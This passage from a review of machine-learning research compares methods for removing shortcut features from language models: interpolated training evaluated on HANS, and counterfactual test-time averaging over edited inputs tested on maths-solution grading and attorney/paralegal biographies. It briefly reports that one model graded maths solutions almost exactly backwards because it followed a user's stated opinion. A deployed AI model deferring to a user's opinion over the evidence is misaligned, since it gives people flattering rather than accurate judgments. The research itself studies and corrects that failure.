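λ is drawn at random between 0 and 0.5 each time, so the majority example always dominates. The main model then has to predict the shared label from *z*. In a high-overlap entailed pair, for example, the overlap signal becomes weaker and less consistent, but the two examples' shared evidence of entailment remains.

The method raised BERT's accuracy on HANS from 62.4% to 75.6% and lowered its accuracy on ordinary MNLI only from 84.9% to 84.6%. It also improved larger models of other kinds. T5 with 3 billion parameters went from 78.9% to 84.5% on HANS. The researchers compared the method with nine others, none of which trains an adversary to predict the shortcut.

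They also measured compression in the same way as Mendelson and Belinkov:

| Method | HANS | Overlap | Subsequence | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 62.4% | 2.9 | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| Product of experts | 69.7% | 3.9 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| Confidence regularisation | 71.9% | 4.5 | 4.2 | 3.2 |
| Last layer retrained | 72.3% | 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| Interpolated learning | 75.6% | 2.7 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

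Korakakis and colleagues conclude that their method reduces the shortcut features in the representation. The evidence for this is weak, because the differences from ordinary training are no larger than the standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.3. The results are stronger evidence that the model can do much better on HANS without encoding the shortcut more clearly. The increase that Mendelson and Belinkov found therefore seems to come from particular losses and not to be necessary for better answers.

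Retraining the last layer gives a rough idea of the noise in the compression scores. If Korakakis and colleagues kept the encoder frozen, as the method normally requires, its vectors should be those of an ordinary model, and the small differences in compression come from the measurement or the training run. The ten-point gain on HANS would again come entirely from a change in how the model uses those vectors. However, *UNMASK* reports no gain from the same method. The two teams formed their balanced groups differently, and their ordinary BERT models also differed by ten points on HANS, so it's hard to say which result is more typical.

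### Averaging over edited inputs

The edits that reveal a shortcut can also cancel its effect. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (October 2026), Matton, Picard and colleagues proposed a method that does this without changing the model's weights. An editor produces one version of each input for every value of the shortcut, and the method returns a weighted average of the model's answers to them. If the editor changes nothing else and the averaging weights don't depend on the shortcut's original value, that value no longer affects the result, because inputs that differ only in the shortcut get the same set of versions.

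The tests used two tasks. In one, a language model classifies a solution to a maths problem as correct or incorrect, and the shortcut is a final sentence giving the user's opinion. In the other, the model classifies a biography as an attorney's or a paralegal's, and the shortcut is gender.

Suppose 95% of the paralegals in the training data are women and 95% of the attorneys are men. Under the method's assumptions, a model trained on these data multiplies the odds of "paralegal" by 19 for a woman and divides them by 19 for a man. If the rest of a biography makes "paralegal" 80% likely, the model gives 98.7% for the female version and 17.4% for the male one. The plain average, 58%, is too low, but the same calculation applies to every biography, so a biography with stronger evidence still gets a higher score. Matton and colleagues prove that averaging with any fixed weights preserves this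 ranking.

Recovering the 80% itself requires weighting each version by the probability of its gender given the rest of the biography, which here is 77% for the female version and 23% for the male one. Matton and colleagues estimate these weights from the probability the language model assigns to each version of the text. Another procedure, Select-CTTA, checks whether the estimates seem reliable and uses equal weights if they don't.

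They tested six models with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters. The fine-tuned models were trained on data with a 95% shortcut, and the test data reversed the association. The figures are ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one.

| Method | Maths, fine-tuned | Occupation, fine-tuned | Maths, not fine-tuned | Occupation, not fine-tuned |
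|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original input only | 0.062 | 0.271 | 0.113 | 0.762 |
| Shortcut removed from the input | 0.659 | 0.919 | 0.619 | 0.785 |
| Equal weights | 0.700 | 0.913 | 0.609 | 0.792 |
| Estimated weights | 0.745 | 0.930 | 0.621 | 0.793 |
| Select-CTTA | 0.725 | 0.930 | 0.609 | 0.792 |
| Training on balanced data | 0.688 | 0.938 | – | – |

The fine-tuned columns show models trained to predict both the input text and the label. The model that scored 0.062 ranked the solutions almost exactly backwards because it followed the user's opinion. Averaging raised the score to about 0.7, as good as training on balanced data. For models trained to predict only the label, estimated weights did worse than equal weights on both tasks, and Select-CTTA chose equal weights.

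The models still encode the shortcut and respond to it in each version, and averaging only cancels that response in the final answer. Averaging also requires knowing the shortcut in advance, running the model two or three times per input and having an editor that can change the shortcut alone. Replacing an opinion sentence is easy, and Claude Opus edited the gender in the biographies. Word overlap in NLI would be harder to edit, because the editor would have to reword one sentence without changing how it relates to the other. In the *UNMASK* audit, one in ten NLI edits failed to keep the correct label.
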